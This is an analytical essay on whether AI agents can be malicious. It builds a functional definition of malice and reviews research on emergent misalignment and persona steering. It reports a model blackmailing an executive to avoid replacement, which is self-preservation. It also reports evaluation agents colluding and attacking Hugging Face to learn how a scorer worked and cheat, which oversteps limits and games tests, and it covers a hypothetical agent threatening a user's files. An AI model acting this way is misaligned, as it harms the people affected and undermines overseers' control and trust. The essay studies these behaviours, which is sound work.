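Unexpectedly, the robot received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that, after real harm, people may look for a human who is truly responsible, or may use blame to teach and prefer to teach whoever is in charge of the robot. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it did not, so the effect needs replication. If the effect is real, it would support separating the two questions about the storage agent, because people might withhold blame from a machine for reasons unrelated to what it wanted.

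By contrast, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, but Stuart and Kneer could not confirm this finding.

The fertilizer study is better evidence about knowledge and blame than about malice. Jarvis uses the fertilizer to grow more potatoes, so the pollution is a side effect, as Ana's loss is in version B. Participants did not generally think any of the three agents wanted to pollute the water. Stuart and Kneer varied only knowledge and left desire for later work. Participants were also told whether Jarvis knew, so their ratings show that they accepted that a robot can have knowledge, but not that they would have inferred it from the robot's behaviour.

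In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People accepted that a company might intend to release a product or want to change its image, but found it odd to say that it was experiencing joy or feeling pain. Even "upset" sounded more natural than "feeling upset". People seem willing to attribute an intention to something without attributing an experience to it. This fits a functional account of malice, but a company consists of conscious people, and "the company wants" may be shorthand for what its managers want.

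We can learn from such experiments what people ordinarily mean by a word. If most people called an agent malicious after learning that it felt nothing, it would be hard to argue that feeling is part of the ordinary concept. But people may use the concept correctly and still be wrong about whether a particular robot has desires, so the experiments can't settle that question. Stuart and Kneer accept that participants' willingness to blame machines doesn't prove that machines deserve blame. They add that blame is a social practice, so a widespread habit of blaming machines could eventually matter in morality and law even if it began as a mistake.

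Researchers could test this more directly by describing version D to two groups and telling only one of them that the agent has no experiences. They would then ask both groups, as separate questions, whether the agent is malicious and whether it deserves blame. If the information reduced blame but not judgments of malice, that would be evidence that people already distinguish malice from blameworthiness. If it reduced both, the result would be harder to interpret, because people might think either that malice must be felt or that an agent without feelings cannot want anything.

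## A functional definition of malice and its hard cases

If an agent can be malicious without being open to blame, a definition of malice can leave out blame as well as experience. Nobody seems to have published a full definition of this kind, but philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have supplied most of the parts. The definition below is a reconstruction from their work, and several of them would reject some of it.

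An agent acts maliciously towards someone if:

1. it represents that person as having interests
2. it believes that its act will set those interests back
3. it wants the setback for its own sake, or out of a settled hostility
4. it acts because of this want and chooses the means itself
5. it keeps the want when circumstances change and when it has nothing else to gain
6. it is not acting in defence, or for a justification that it accepts
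7. the want is its own, and not merely a user's want that it is carrying out.

The closest published definition is of spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some circumstances, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. That covers roughly the first three conditions for malice.

### What goes wrong without each condition

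A program that keeps one number in a spreadsheet as low as it can would ruin Ben if that number happened to be his pension. But it would have no attitude towards Ben, because it doesn't represent him. The definition mentions interests rather than preferences because the two can conflict. Someone who hates a recovering gambler might send him free casino chips, which gives him what he most wants that evening and still harms him.

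The agent must also believe that its act will do harm. A man hates his neighbour but waters her roses because his wife insists, not knowing that the can holds weedkiller. He would like the neighbour to suffer, and he has killed her roses, but watering them was not malicious.

Auctions show why a definition of malice should require that the agent want the harm for its own sake. In an Israeli auction of 5G frequencies in 2020, the Cellcom group had to pay 30% more than a competitor for an inferior bundle, and its chief executive tweeted that the other bidders "chose to hurt us". They may have, but *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* points out that telecoms companies also compete outside the auction, so driving up a rival's costs can be profitable later. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham model bidders who value their competitors' losses as well as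 their own profit, and they give both spite and later advantage as motives. Without the requirement, a bidder who raised a rival's costs only for profit would count as malicious. Some people do seem to find destruction rewarding in itself, according to research on the "Joy of Destruction" cited in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*.

The definition includes the words "or out of a settled hostility" to cover Baehr's example of a soldier who hates the enemy troops only because of the war. Anyone who agrees with Adams that malice is opposition to the good for its own sake would need to remove those words.

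An agent can want to harm someone without that want explaining what it does. If a bailiff who has long wished Ana ill evicts her on a court order, but would have evicted his best friend on the same order, the eviction is not a malicious act, even though he is malicious. The definition also requires the agent to choose its own means, which excludes programs with a single built-in response, such as one that locks the account of anyone on a list. An agent that wants Ana to suffer will look for another way when the first one fails.

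Persistence excludes flashes of temper. For a few seconds, a driver may want the man who has just cut in front of him to crash, and want it for its own sake. If he honks then, most people would call him angry rather than malicious. A lasting want can still have a trigger, as when an agent always wants to hurt whoever has crossed it. Macé and colleagues count this sort of vengefulness as a kind of spite.

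The condition about justification is the hardest to get right. A judge may want a murderer to lose his freedom simply because he deserves to, and without an exception for justified harm, the judge would count as malicious. But almost everyone with a grudge can offer a justification. Baehr discusses Hugh Auld, who forbade his wife to teach the enslaved Frederick Douglass to read, partly on the ground that learning would make Douglass unhappy. Baehr regards Auld's attitude as malevolent because this was not a reasonable basis for opposing Douglass's education.

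We could tighten the condition by asking whether the act depends on the justification. Auld would presumably have stopped the lessons even if he had learned that reading makes people happy, since he also complained that it would make Douglass unmanageable. An engineer could run the same check on a machine by removing the justification and seeing whether the machine carries on. But this check would excuse a sincere fanatic, who would stop persecuting his victims if he came to think them innocent. To count him as malicious, we need Baehr's stricter rule, which excuses an agent only if it has good reasons for its belief. Someone then has to judge whether the reasons are good, and a log of the agent's states isn't enough to decide that. This standard of reasonableness means the definition is no longer purely functional, but it still doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

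Finally, the want has to be the agent's own. Suppose an assistant adopts whatever its current user wants. It wants Ana to fail only while a user who hates her is logged in, so the ill will is the user's. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes a similar idea in law, the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty of the crime himself. One test of ownership is whether the want would outlast the instruction. Ownership can't depend on where the want came from, because nobody chooses their first desires.

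### The definition in symbols

Let a be the agent, v the victim, x the act, and h the state of affairs in which v is worse off. B and D are the operators for belief and desire from the cognitive calculus, without the times, and D\* means wanting something for its own sake. Then

Malicious(a, x, v) ⇔ Int(a, v) ∧ B(a, x brings about h) ∧ W ∧ Because(a, x, W) ∧ Stable(a, W) ∧ ¬Just(a, x) ∧ Own(a, W)

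where

W = D\*(a, h) ∨ (D(a, h) ∧ Enemy(a, v)).

| Term | Reading | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Int(a, v) | a represents v as having interests | Partly: Baehr also wants a to see, or to have once seen, some good in them |
| B(a, x brings about h) | a believes that x will set v back | Hardly |
| W | a wants the setback for its own sake, or as v's enemy | Yes: Adams would drop the part about enemies |
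| Because(a, x, W) | a does x because of W and chooses the means | Only for malice as an attitude, which may never lead to an act |
| Stable(a, W) | W survives changes of circumstance and incentive | Yes, for single acts |
| ¬Just(a, x) | a has no defence or accepted justification for x | Yes: Hume excludes all provoked harm, while Baehr excuses only the reasonable |
| Own(a, W) | W is a's own want | Yes, when somebody else put it there |

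No term refers to experience, though Smithies, who ties desire to pleasure, would say that D brings it in.

### The chess engine

A chess engine tries to make its opponent lose, and it does little else. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* uses a formula that seems to fit it:

utility = (1 − α) × own profit − α × opponent's profit.

The spite coefficient α runs from 0, where a player cares only about its own profit, to 1, where it cares only about the opponent's loss. "Malicious" is the paper's term for a player with α = 1.

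In chess, however, the opponent's profit is the engine's own profit with the sign reversed. If the engine's profit is p, its utility is (1 − α)p + αp = p, which doesn't depend on α. A spiteful engine and an indifferent one would therefore play the same moves, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. We would have to offer the engine a choice outside the game, such as whether a beaten opponent should receive a consolation prize that takes nothing from the engine. An ordinary engine could not make this choice, because it represents pieces and positions but not an opponent who might mind losing. It therefore fails the condition about interests and isn't malicious.

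Training on zero-sum games is more worrying than the games themselves. Macé and colleagues warn that a system trained on many such games may come to value harming others in general, because lowering another player's reward reliably leads to success in them. The same could happen when developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals. A general-purpose agent trained in either way might try to harm Ana at the office even though her loss would gain it nothing, and so could be malicious in a way that no chess engine is.

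### The worm

Suppose Ana turns a man down for a job, and he later writes a computer worm that searches every machine it reaches for her name and deletes what it finds. The worm is an instrument of his malice, but it has no more ill will than a letter bomb, because it only matches strings of letters and doesn't represent anyone's interests or want anything.

Suppose the man instead builds a more capable worm that can plan, gives it the goal of making Ana's life go badly, and later repents and tries to recall it. The worm hides from him, learns that she has moved to another company and starts sending her new manager forged complaints. It is now acting against his wishes, so the want is no longer merely his. Under the definition, both are malicious at the start, but only the worm is at the end. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* separates similar cases in law. An owner who uses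 a program to commit a crime is guilty, as the user of any tool would be, but no one may be criminally responsible when a program has learned harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

### The villain

An actor playing Iago ruins Othello in the play, but he doesn't believe that he is harming a real person. The same is true of a language model that writes Iago's lines, however venomous they are.

A model that plays a villain while it has access to real files is harder to judge. Suppose a user tells the storage agent to play a character who loathes Ana, and the agent, in character, deletes her actual folder. If it thought the folder was part of the fiction, it made a terrible mistake but bore her no ill will. If it knew the folder was real, we have to ask whether it wanted her loss or only wanted to play the part well. Its intentions won't settle this, because an instruction can create an intention,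 as it did when Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It would be more informative to restore the folder, tell the agent that the role-play is over and leave the folder within its reach. If the agent deletes the folder again, it still wants her loss after the role-play has ended.

A role that never ends is a harder case for the definition. Offstage, actors want things that can conflict with what their characters want. A model that stays in character in every conversation may have no other wants to compare with the villain's, in which case the definition attributes the villain's malice to the model. Some people will object that the model might still represent itself as playing a part, but if a man spent twenty years ruining his real neighbours, thinking of himself as an actor would do little to excuse him.

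### The agent that is wrong about harm

Suppose an agent wants to hurt Ana and has concluded, from bad evidence, that praise destroys people's ability to work. It fills her inbox with compliments, which make her happy. The agent still meets every condition for malice, because the definition refers to what the agent believes. This seems right, and it is consistent with English law, under which a person can be guilty of attempting to murder somebody who is already dead.

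The law also limits how far a defendant's own view counts. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes the case of Taaffe, who carried cannabis into Britain believing that it was currency and that importing currency was a crime. The courts judged him on the facts as he believed them to be but applied the actual law, under which importing currency was not a crime, and found him not guilty.

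A similar limit makes sense for malice. An agent can be wrong about a good deal of what harms people and still be malicious, but it can't be wrong about everything. The agent that sends compliments is wrong about the effects of praise, but it knows what it is for a person to do badly. A different agent might apply the word "harm" to being in an even-numbered room, expect nothing bad to follow from being in one, and work hard to get Ana into room 12. This agent doesn't want to harm her in any sense that matters, because its idea of harm has nothing to do with what people avoid or suffer from.

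The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent that believes pain strengthens children, and hurts them for their own good, isn't malicious at all.

### The threat made only to deter

Suppose a storage agent tells Ana that it will delete her folder if she cuts its quota again, but it would rather not delete her files. Lawyers would call this a conditional intention, which can be enough for a crime. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had no intention of killing anyone because he threatened to kill only drivers who refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Malice requires more than a conditional intention, because a malicious agent wants the harm itself, and this agent only wants to keep its quota.

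We can distinguish such an agent from a spiteful one by how each would have Ana respond if it could choose. The deterrer would have her obey, while the spiteful agent would have her defy it so that it could delete the folder.

The difference also appears after a threat has failed. A pure deterrer has little reason to punish Ana if it will never deal with her again and no one else will hear of it, unless it has committed itself to doing so. Humans often punish anyway. A review of research on revenge, which Macé and colleagues quote, reports that people in economic games retaliate against partners they know they will not meet again, and that they fit the punishment to the offence more than to its likely effect on future behaviour.

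Deterrence can also produce actual malice. An agent that wants revenge makes more believable threats than one that is only calculating, so others give way to it more often. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour a spiteful agent for this reason. They add that training may do nothing to keep its punishments moderate, because if every agent behaves well for fear of endless retaliation, the retaliation never happens during training and is never selected against. An agent that acquired a desire for revenge in this way would meet the definition of malice, even if the desire had once been useful.

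### The five versions of Ana's case

The table assumes that the agent understands that losing her work is bad for Ana, except in version A.

| Version | Malicious? | What decides it | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fault) | No | Nothing in the agent registers the loss | A different cause for the deletion |
| B (disk space) | No | It wants space, and would spare the files if it had a second disk | It picks her folder over an equally large one that nobody needs, because the loss will hurt her |
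| C (contest) | No, though Baehr might disagree | Her loss is only a means | It has made Ana an enemy and obstructs her in other matters too |
| D (ranking) | Yes | It meets every condition, provided that the ranking lasts | The ranking disappears when a user withdraws an order |
| E (quota) | Yes, if it wants harm in return for harm | It has no good justification, since a smaller quota doesn't warrant destroying irreplaceable work | It only wants to stop her cutting the quota again |

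The wording of the justification condition matters most in Version E. If accepting a justification were enough to excuse an agent, then an agent that sincerely believes in an eye for an eye would be excused, and so would most human avengers. This is a strong reason to follow Baehr and require the justification to be reasonable.

### Malice by degree

We can use the formula for spite to calculate how much malice it takes to change a decision. Suppose the storage agent can choose a plan from which it and Ana each gain 4, or a plan from which it gains 2 and she loses 2. The first plan is worth 4 − 8α to the agent and the second is worth 2 whatever α is, so the agent's choice changes at α = 0.25. An agent with α = 0.1 gets 3.2 from the first plan and chooses it. An agent with α = 0.3 would get only 1.6 from the first plan, so it chooses the second, which hurts Ana.

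Reserving the label "malicious" for α = 1 is therefore too strict for ordinary use. A player with α = 1 gives its own profit no weight, and few human tormentors disregard their own interests so completely. The bidders in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* are at the other extreme, since they hurt a rival only when they can do so without hurting themselves. They have a little malice if they aim to cause the rival's loss.

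We can measure an agent's malice by how much it would give up to do harm, but also by how much harm it wants to do and how many people it wants to harm. Macé and colleagues distinguish spite towards everyone from spite towards a particular group and from vengefulness. They report that an unconditional wish to cause others large losses is rare in humans, while hostility to outsiders is more common. These measures don't always rank agents the same way. One agent might give up everything it has to make Ana lose a game of cards, and another might give up almost nothing to make a whole city ill. It isn't obvious which is more malicious, and I doubt a single number could settle the question.

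### Malicious acts and malicious characters

The definition covers acts, but we also call people malicious when they are asleep or have no opportunity to hurt anyone, so we need an account of character too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate about evil. Some theorists hold that an evil person regularly does, wants or feels evil things, while others require only a disposition to do so. Luke Russell argues against tying evil character to regular evil action, using the example of a killer who broods for years and then attacks once. One could reply that the killer has evil desires throughout those years. But someone stranded on a desert island might lose even the desires, for lack of anyone to direct them at, and regain them as soon as a victim came ashore.

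The disposition view suits machines better. The storage agent may run for a single night, which is too short to form habits, but it could still be disposed all night to hurt Ana whenever it got the chance.

A test based on dispositions can also include too many people. Most participants in Milgram's obedience experiments gave the shocks they were told to give. Russell therefore counts only what a person is strongly disposed to do when nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressing them. Todd Calder replies that Milgram's participants were surprised and distressed, and might have refused to come back for a second session, in which case they had no lasting disposition to give the shocks. Similarly, if a model acts against Ana only after a user has pressed it for hours, its disposition may not count because it depends on that pressure, or the model may have no lasting disposition at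 all.

Someone who is not malicious by character can surely still do one malicious thing. A kind man might spend one bitter afternoon planning how to humiliate his brother, do it, and never want anything of the sort again. The persistence condition seems to rule him out, so it has to mean different things for acts and for characters. For an act, the want must be robust at the time. That afternoon, the man would still have wanted the humiliation even if it had brought him no advantage and even if his first plan had failed. For a character, the want or the disposition to form it must also last, though it need not be very hard to dislodge. Calder compares Darlene, whose disposition to do evil is firmly fixed, with Geoff, who has the same disposition but is so capricious that he might lose it next month. It isn't clear that only Darlene is an evil person.

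A malicious character also need not be malicious towards everybody. The encyclopedia describes Bob, who regularly tortures children for fun but is genuinely kind to the elderly. Similarly, an agent that hates only Ana is no less malicious towards her if it takes good care of her colleagues' files.

### The complaint that trivial programs qualify

A programmer could write a dozen lines of code that check whether Ana has any files, delete the largest and check again. The programmer could name one variable "ana_interests" and another "ill_will". If the programmer moves Ana's folder, the program still finds it. A critic will say that the definition counts this toy program as malicious, and that this result must be a mistake.

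Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural test of intention may apply to any system that adapts when someone changes its environment, and many systems do. Ashton and Franklin find something like belief in simple learning programs, but wonder whether they are stretching the word "belief" too far.

The best reply is that the variable names are irrelevant and the toy fails almost every condition. It doesn't represent Ana's interests, because it would act the same way if she wanted those files deleted. If she started working on paper, it couldn't adapt. To represent someone's interests, an agent needs to recognise many kinds of setback and know which matter more. To want a setback, it needs to be able to use this knowledge to find means that nobody gave it.

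This reply leaves a grey area between the toy and a human enemy. Some programs understand two kinds of harm, others twenty, and no exact number marks where malice begins. But belief and desire in animals have no exact starting point either, and we still say that dogs want things. A defender of the definition should accept that some fairly simple machines could have a limited and crude form of malice.

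### The complaint that hatred is missing

The opposite complaint is that the seven conditions describe a course of action rather than an attitude. Baehr was not sure that the demon that deceives people for amusement was hostile enough, and an agent could apparently meet all seven conditions with no more hostile feeling than someone completing a crossword.

The best reply starts by distinguishing hatred from ill will. A woman may feel hatred whenever she thinks of the drunk driver who killed her son, yet not be malicious, because she wants nothing bad to happen to him. Perhaps she thinks he has been through enough. A man who coldly spends ten years ruining his former partner is malicious even though he feels nothing at the time. So hatred is not sufficient for malice and, it seems, not necessary at the moment of acting. A critic can still insist that a malicious being must be capable of hatred,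 but would then have to explain what that capacity contributes when the agent feels no hatred.

A defender could also concede that malice requires the functional side of hatred, such as keeping track of how the victim is doing. This would exclude more of the trivial programs, but also an agent in version D that ranked Ana's loss above her success, acted on that ranking whenever it could and otherwise ignored her. Such an agent wants Ana to be harmed only for the sake of the harm, which is the basic idea of malice the definition started with.

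## What experiments on current AI systems show

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. To decide whether such a model is malicious, we have to ask whether it knows it is doing harm, intends the harm, and wants it for its own sake, and whether that desire lasts and is the model's own.

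### Malicious answers from flawed code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by an answer that contained a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, neither of which produced the effect. The second control suggests that the model generalised from the apparent purpose of the code and not only from its flaws.

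In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also causes it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Their measure of misalignment counts answers that promote anything illegal or unethical, as well as answers that show malicious intent to harm or control humans. These scores overstate malice, because someone can recommend robbing a bank without wishing anybody ill.

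The rates also depend on how researchers count harmful answers. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of flawed data and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. The version trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, and the version trained on bad security advice did so for 97%. The rates for a single attempt were lower, so a model can give both harmful and harmless answers to the same question.

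These models showed little sign of knowing how harmful their answers were. When Weckauff and colleagues asked them to predict how harmful a judge would rate their answers, all predicted ratings that were too low for harmful answers and too high for harmless ones. Poor guesses tend towards the middle of the scale, so these errors may reflect ignorance rather than a distorted view of harm.

The models' self-descriptions did not always match their behaviour either. The researchers described a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one, and asked each model which it resembled. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice almost always chose the misaligned one, while the model trained on insecure code chose the well-behaved one every time. That model also picked out its own harmless answers 97% of the time, but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time.

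We shouldn't treat these choices as confessions or denials. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, a model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself misaligned because such a character would, without examining its own workings. An agent can also be malicious without admitting it. Emergent misalignment largely meets the condition that the want be the model's own, because no user asks for the malice.

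The same study trained some of the bad-advice models on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and those models then gave fewer harmful answers. But training on examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount. A model's claims about its experience are poor evidence that it has any, and here they did not predict how harmful its answers were either.

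These models most clearly fail the stability condition. Someone who wanted Ana to suffer would still want that if an email ended with a stray word. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random scraps of text to the end of eight questions, which barely changed their meaning. Depending on the model, the average "evilness" of the answers to a question varied by roughly 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale.

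Wang and colleagues also found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the effect of the insecure code. This is weaker evidence that the effect was unstable than it seems, because retraining changes the agent rather than its circumstances. A man cured of a grudge by a drug would still have held the grudge before he took it.

### Rival explanations

The most common explanation is that the training brings out a character the model could already portray. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the malicious behaviour of the fine-tuned versions. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned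 a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Later studies support parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) searched a million web documents for text that matched such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a persona structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking that structure during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the persona structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because the model had no bad behaviour to generalise.

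*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to stay in character. As evidence, it reports that after the training, the model's answers vary more when it is asked the same question repeatedly under the same persona.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity on each of 822 questions and its average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more evil answers to the questions with smaller distances. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the questions perfectly. But models simply told to be evil showed almost no correlation on average.

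The results behind that average varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in one model, about as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a persona. A persona might in any case appear more strongly on topics that resemble its training.

If Li and colleagues are right, these models are poor candidates for malice, because a desire to harm people should appear whenever a model has the chance to harm them, not mainly when it answers familiar kinds of question. If the persona account is right, the model resembles an actor who never stops playing a villain. But on either account, a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of its intentions. We would learn more by giving such a model real files to manage and checking whether it makes plans against anyone.

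### A direction for "evil"

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how they work. As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers prompt the model to give evil answers and then harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

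evil direction = average activation in evil answers − average activation in harmless answers.

If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), the direction would be (3, 0). Researchers can "steer" the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it writes. Adding it tends to make the answers more evil, and subtracting it tends to make them less evil. An evil persona asked about a neighbour's lost wallet might recommend keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.

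Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activation changes the behaviour. A functional definition of malice requires a state that causes behaviour, and this direction meets that requirement. But the direction may represent that an evil character is speaking, rather than a wish for anyone to come to harm.

Several results favour that reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used models that had been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as assistants. They extracted the direction from text about a character named Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm". The direction appeared within the first 0.22% of that initial training, and it still steered the finished chat model. A program that predicts novels and news reports has to represent cruel people, but it can do so without sharing their wishes, as a novelist can.

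The "evil" direction also combines motives that a definition of malice has to separate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil texts into psychologist Roy Baumeister's four categories: harm as a means, harm after a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means corresponds to version C, where the storage agent deletes Ana's work to win a contest. Sadism is closer to version D, where the agent wants only her loss. When we steer a model towards "evil", we can't tell which of these motives, if any, we have strengthened.

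Suppose an engineer steers the storage agent in this direction and it deletes Ana's folder. To test whether the agent wanted her to lose her work or was portraying someone who did, the engineer could keep the steering constant and let it choose between deleting the real folder and writing a scene in which a villain deletes it. Unlike an agent that only portrays malice, one that wants Ana to lose her work has a reason to prefer deleting the real folder.

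### Anger, desperation and blackmail

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, from Anthropic, had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and extracted a direction for each emotion. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience.

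In one test, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

The model's blackmail is deliberate and takes into account that exposure would hurt Kyle. But the threat is a means of staying in service. If Kyle gave in, humiliating him would serve no further purpose for the model, so the model resembles an agent that threatens Ana's files to protect its storage quota.

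With strong steering towards "angry", the model instead told the entire company about the affair and wrote "Let him BURN". Of the results here, this comes closest to spite, because the model hurt Kyle and lost its leverage over him by doing so.

Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. If so, the model may have failed to consider that it would lose its leverage, rather than knowingly accepting that loss to ruin Kyle. Researchers could remind it of the loss just before it sends the email. They could also guarantee that it will stay in service and see whether it still exposes him. Even if it did, they would have produced the anger themselves through steering, and they would need to find the same behaviour without steering before calling the desire to ruin him the model's own.

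Anger can also occur without malice. The "angry" direction was active when Claude considered and then refused a request to make a game more engaging for young, low-income players who were already spending heavily. The refusal was an attempt to protect those players.

Baehr's settled hostility would require a longer-lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to write. The model uses the same directions for users, fictional characters and its own assistant character. The researchers trained a detector for lasting emotional states, but it did not work well on ordinary text. A grudge could still persist in some other form, because the model can use earlier parts of a conversation to recover who did what to whom.

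They also object to dismissing these patterns as "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by playing a character. That gives Kyle good reason to worry about the character's anger, but it doesn't settle whether the model wants anything that would persist after the role ends.

### Malice in someone else

A model can also represent malice when judging another person. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 4 12B a story about Dr Bauer, who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that nobody received. In most versions, Bauer reports the fraud. They asked the model to rate Bauer's possible motives, including duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. On a six-point scale, it rated the wish to harm between 0.47 and 0.97 points lower than people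 did.

The low ratings could mean that the model did not infer malice, or that it inferred malice but didn't report it. To find out, Wu and Shi trained probes, simple detectors that identify a motive from the model's activations. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in why the person acted. The researchers then recorded the probe's output and the model's rating at the same point in the same prompt, and put both on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

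| Motive, when Bauer reports the fraud inside the clinic | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the differences were within the margin of error, so the probe found no hidden suspicion. For duty and concern, the model reported much more than the probe detected.

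Gemma could identify a hostile motive when the story gave a reason for one. In a similar story about an insurance employee, at most 1% of its free-text explanations mentioned a wish to harm colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

These results all concern the motives Gemma attributes to others, not its own wishes. When Wu and Shi pushed its activations towards the wish to harm, its ratings of that motive in Bauer rose to the human level. If researchers detect malice in a model's activations, they therefore still have to find out whose malice the model is representing, and whether that state affects how the model itself treats people.

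The absence of hidden suspicion also does not prove that models lack hidden malice. Wu and Shi read the internal states of one fairly small model, and their probes can detect only one kind of signal. But researchers could adapt their comparison to an agent's own actions by probing the storage agent while it chooses whether to delete Ana's folder, then comparing the result with the reason the agent gives.

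### The break-in at Hugging Face

Real incidents can reveal an agent's aims better than questionnaires. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

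The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they intended to gain access. But they wanted access in order to learn how the scorer worked, and any damage to Hugging Face seems to have been at most a side effect. Ward and colleagues' test for intention makes this distinction more precise. If the agents had been certain to learn how the scorer worked without attacking, most of them would probably have had no reason to attack. They would still have wanted the information if someone else had been certain to cause Hugging Face the same damage. Nobody tested these predictions, but they follow from the motive METR describes.

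Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents' other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources. He adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He does not list hurting Hugging Face or its users as a reason.

METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective". They did this to help other agents cheat, not to make anyone worse off.

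The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it, and says those systems are often unreliable. Written reasoning can also omit the causes of behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "desperate", it cheated more on programming tasks, sometimes without any visible sign of desperation in its text. Still, the agents' activity fits the stated motive. Most of their messages before the attack concerned ways to fool the evaluation, which suggests that hurting Hugging Face was not their main aim.

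### Evidence of a lasting desire for harm

A convincing experiment would have to show that a model tries to harm someone when it has nothing else to gain, and keeps trying when the wording, the method and the occasion change. The table compares the closest results so far with that standard.

| Evidence needed | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model harms someone with nothing else to gain | Claude, steered towards anger, exposes Kyle | A trial in which its survival is already guaranteed |
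| It knowingly pays a price to do so | In *neuralFOMO*, a Qwen model gives up four points to lower an opponent's score | A choice that cannot improve its relative position |
| The want survives irrelevant changes | Models trained on flawed code give malicious answers on many subjects | Consistent answers when the wording changes slightly |
| The want is the model's own | Malicious answers appear although no user asks for them | Evidence that the model plans to harm anyone |
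| A state about the victim's harm causes the act | The "evil" direction changes behaviour | Evidence that the state concerns a victim and not a character |

None of these studies gives evidence of a stable desire to cause harm for its own sake. We can't combine their results into such evidence either, because they come from different models in different circumstances. For instance, the angry Claude gave something up, but it was being strongly steered at the time. The models trained on flawed code needed no steering, but they didn't have to give anything up.

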